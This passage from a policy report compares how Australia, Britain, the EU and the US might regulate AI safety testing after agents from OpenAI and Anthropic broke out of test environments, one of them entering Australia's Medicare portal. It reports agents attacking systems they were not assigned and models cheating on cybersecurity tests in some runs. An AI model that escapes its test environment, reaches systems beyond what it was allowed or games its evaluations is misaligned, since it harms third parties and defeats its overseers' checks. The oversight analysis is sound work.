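Australia has come closest to regulating the tests themselves. The Medicare breach apparently broke no existing Australian law, and by November the federal police hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety standards, prompt incident reporting and a new regulator. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the regulator would oversee safety controls during development as well as after release. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm of this kind.

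The Australian parliamentary inquiry has since published 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The inquiry recommends placing evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It also recommends that regulators not be allowed to penalise a company based on what it is required to report, though they could still investigate independently. This is a good answer to the problem that a company that searches for incidents creates evidence against itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their training outside Australia, so Australia would have to rely partly on other countries' AI safety institutes to check that training.

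A British parliamentary committee has called for a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Companies would also have to report near misses. OpenAI's agents had misused the same service for two months before the July attack, and an outside body might have taken those early cases more seriously.

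The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the code of practice that many developers follow also calls for risk assessment during development. A model that a company keeps for internal research is the hardest case, because it may never reach the market.

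| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | In force, with an inquiry under way | Possibly, but only after harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before a House committee | Largely exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Loss of control during a test could count |
| Australian standards and regulator | Announced, with legislation planned for 2027 | Covered during development |
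| British AI Safety and Security Bill | Recommended by a committee | Covered, with a power to pause them |
| EU AI Act | In force | Partly covered, mainly for models meant for the market |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon as saying that society's representatives should make more of these decisions "so we are not making all these decisions". A reporting duty is one of the easier rules for a developer to accept, because the developer would have to disclose a failed test but could still run tests without asking anyone's permission.

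### What stricter permission would cost

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the official standard and stop there when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This is a real danger if the standard is a checklist. But the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins show little sign of that competition. In those tests, two leading developers ran agents without their usual safeguards in environments they hadn't checked properly.

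Fewer tests would be a more serious drawback. If developers had to wait two months for permission to run an escape test but could release a model without waiting, they would release models untested. They could also run the same experiment and call it training, move it to a country without permits, or keep fewer records. Keeping fewer records would be especially harmful, because Anthropic found its incidents by reading old ones. Small outside groups would suffer most because, unlike large developers, they can't afford a compliance department.

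A permit based on the purpose of a test would also miss many dangerous cases. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching health spending, so no rule about hacking or escape tests would have applied to it. Permission would be better based on what the agent can reach and which safeguards are off. A developer would then only have to record the test plan before testing an agent on a fully disconnected network, but would need an independent check before running a capable agent without safeguards on a network with any route to the internet, whatever the agent's task.

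The reviewer could reasonably assume that some agents would ignore their assigned target. In July the UK institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, in 8% to 14% of runs. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs included an attack on a system other than the intended target. If its cheating rate was within that range, it attacked the wrong system in roughly 4% to 7% of all its runs. At 5%, a developer running 1,000 agents should expect about 50 to attack the wrong system, and the reviewer needs to find out what those agents could reach.

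Such a check would probably have prevented the incidents that Anthropic found in July, because anyone who tested the internet connection would have found it open. OpenAI's case is less certain, since its agents used flaws that nobody knew about. But agents had taken control of the same service less than two weeks before the tests restarted, so an independent reviewer with the power to refuse the tests would have had good reason to refuse them until OpenAI replaced the service or cut it off from the internet.
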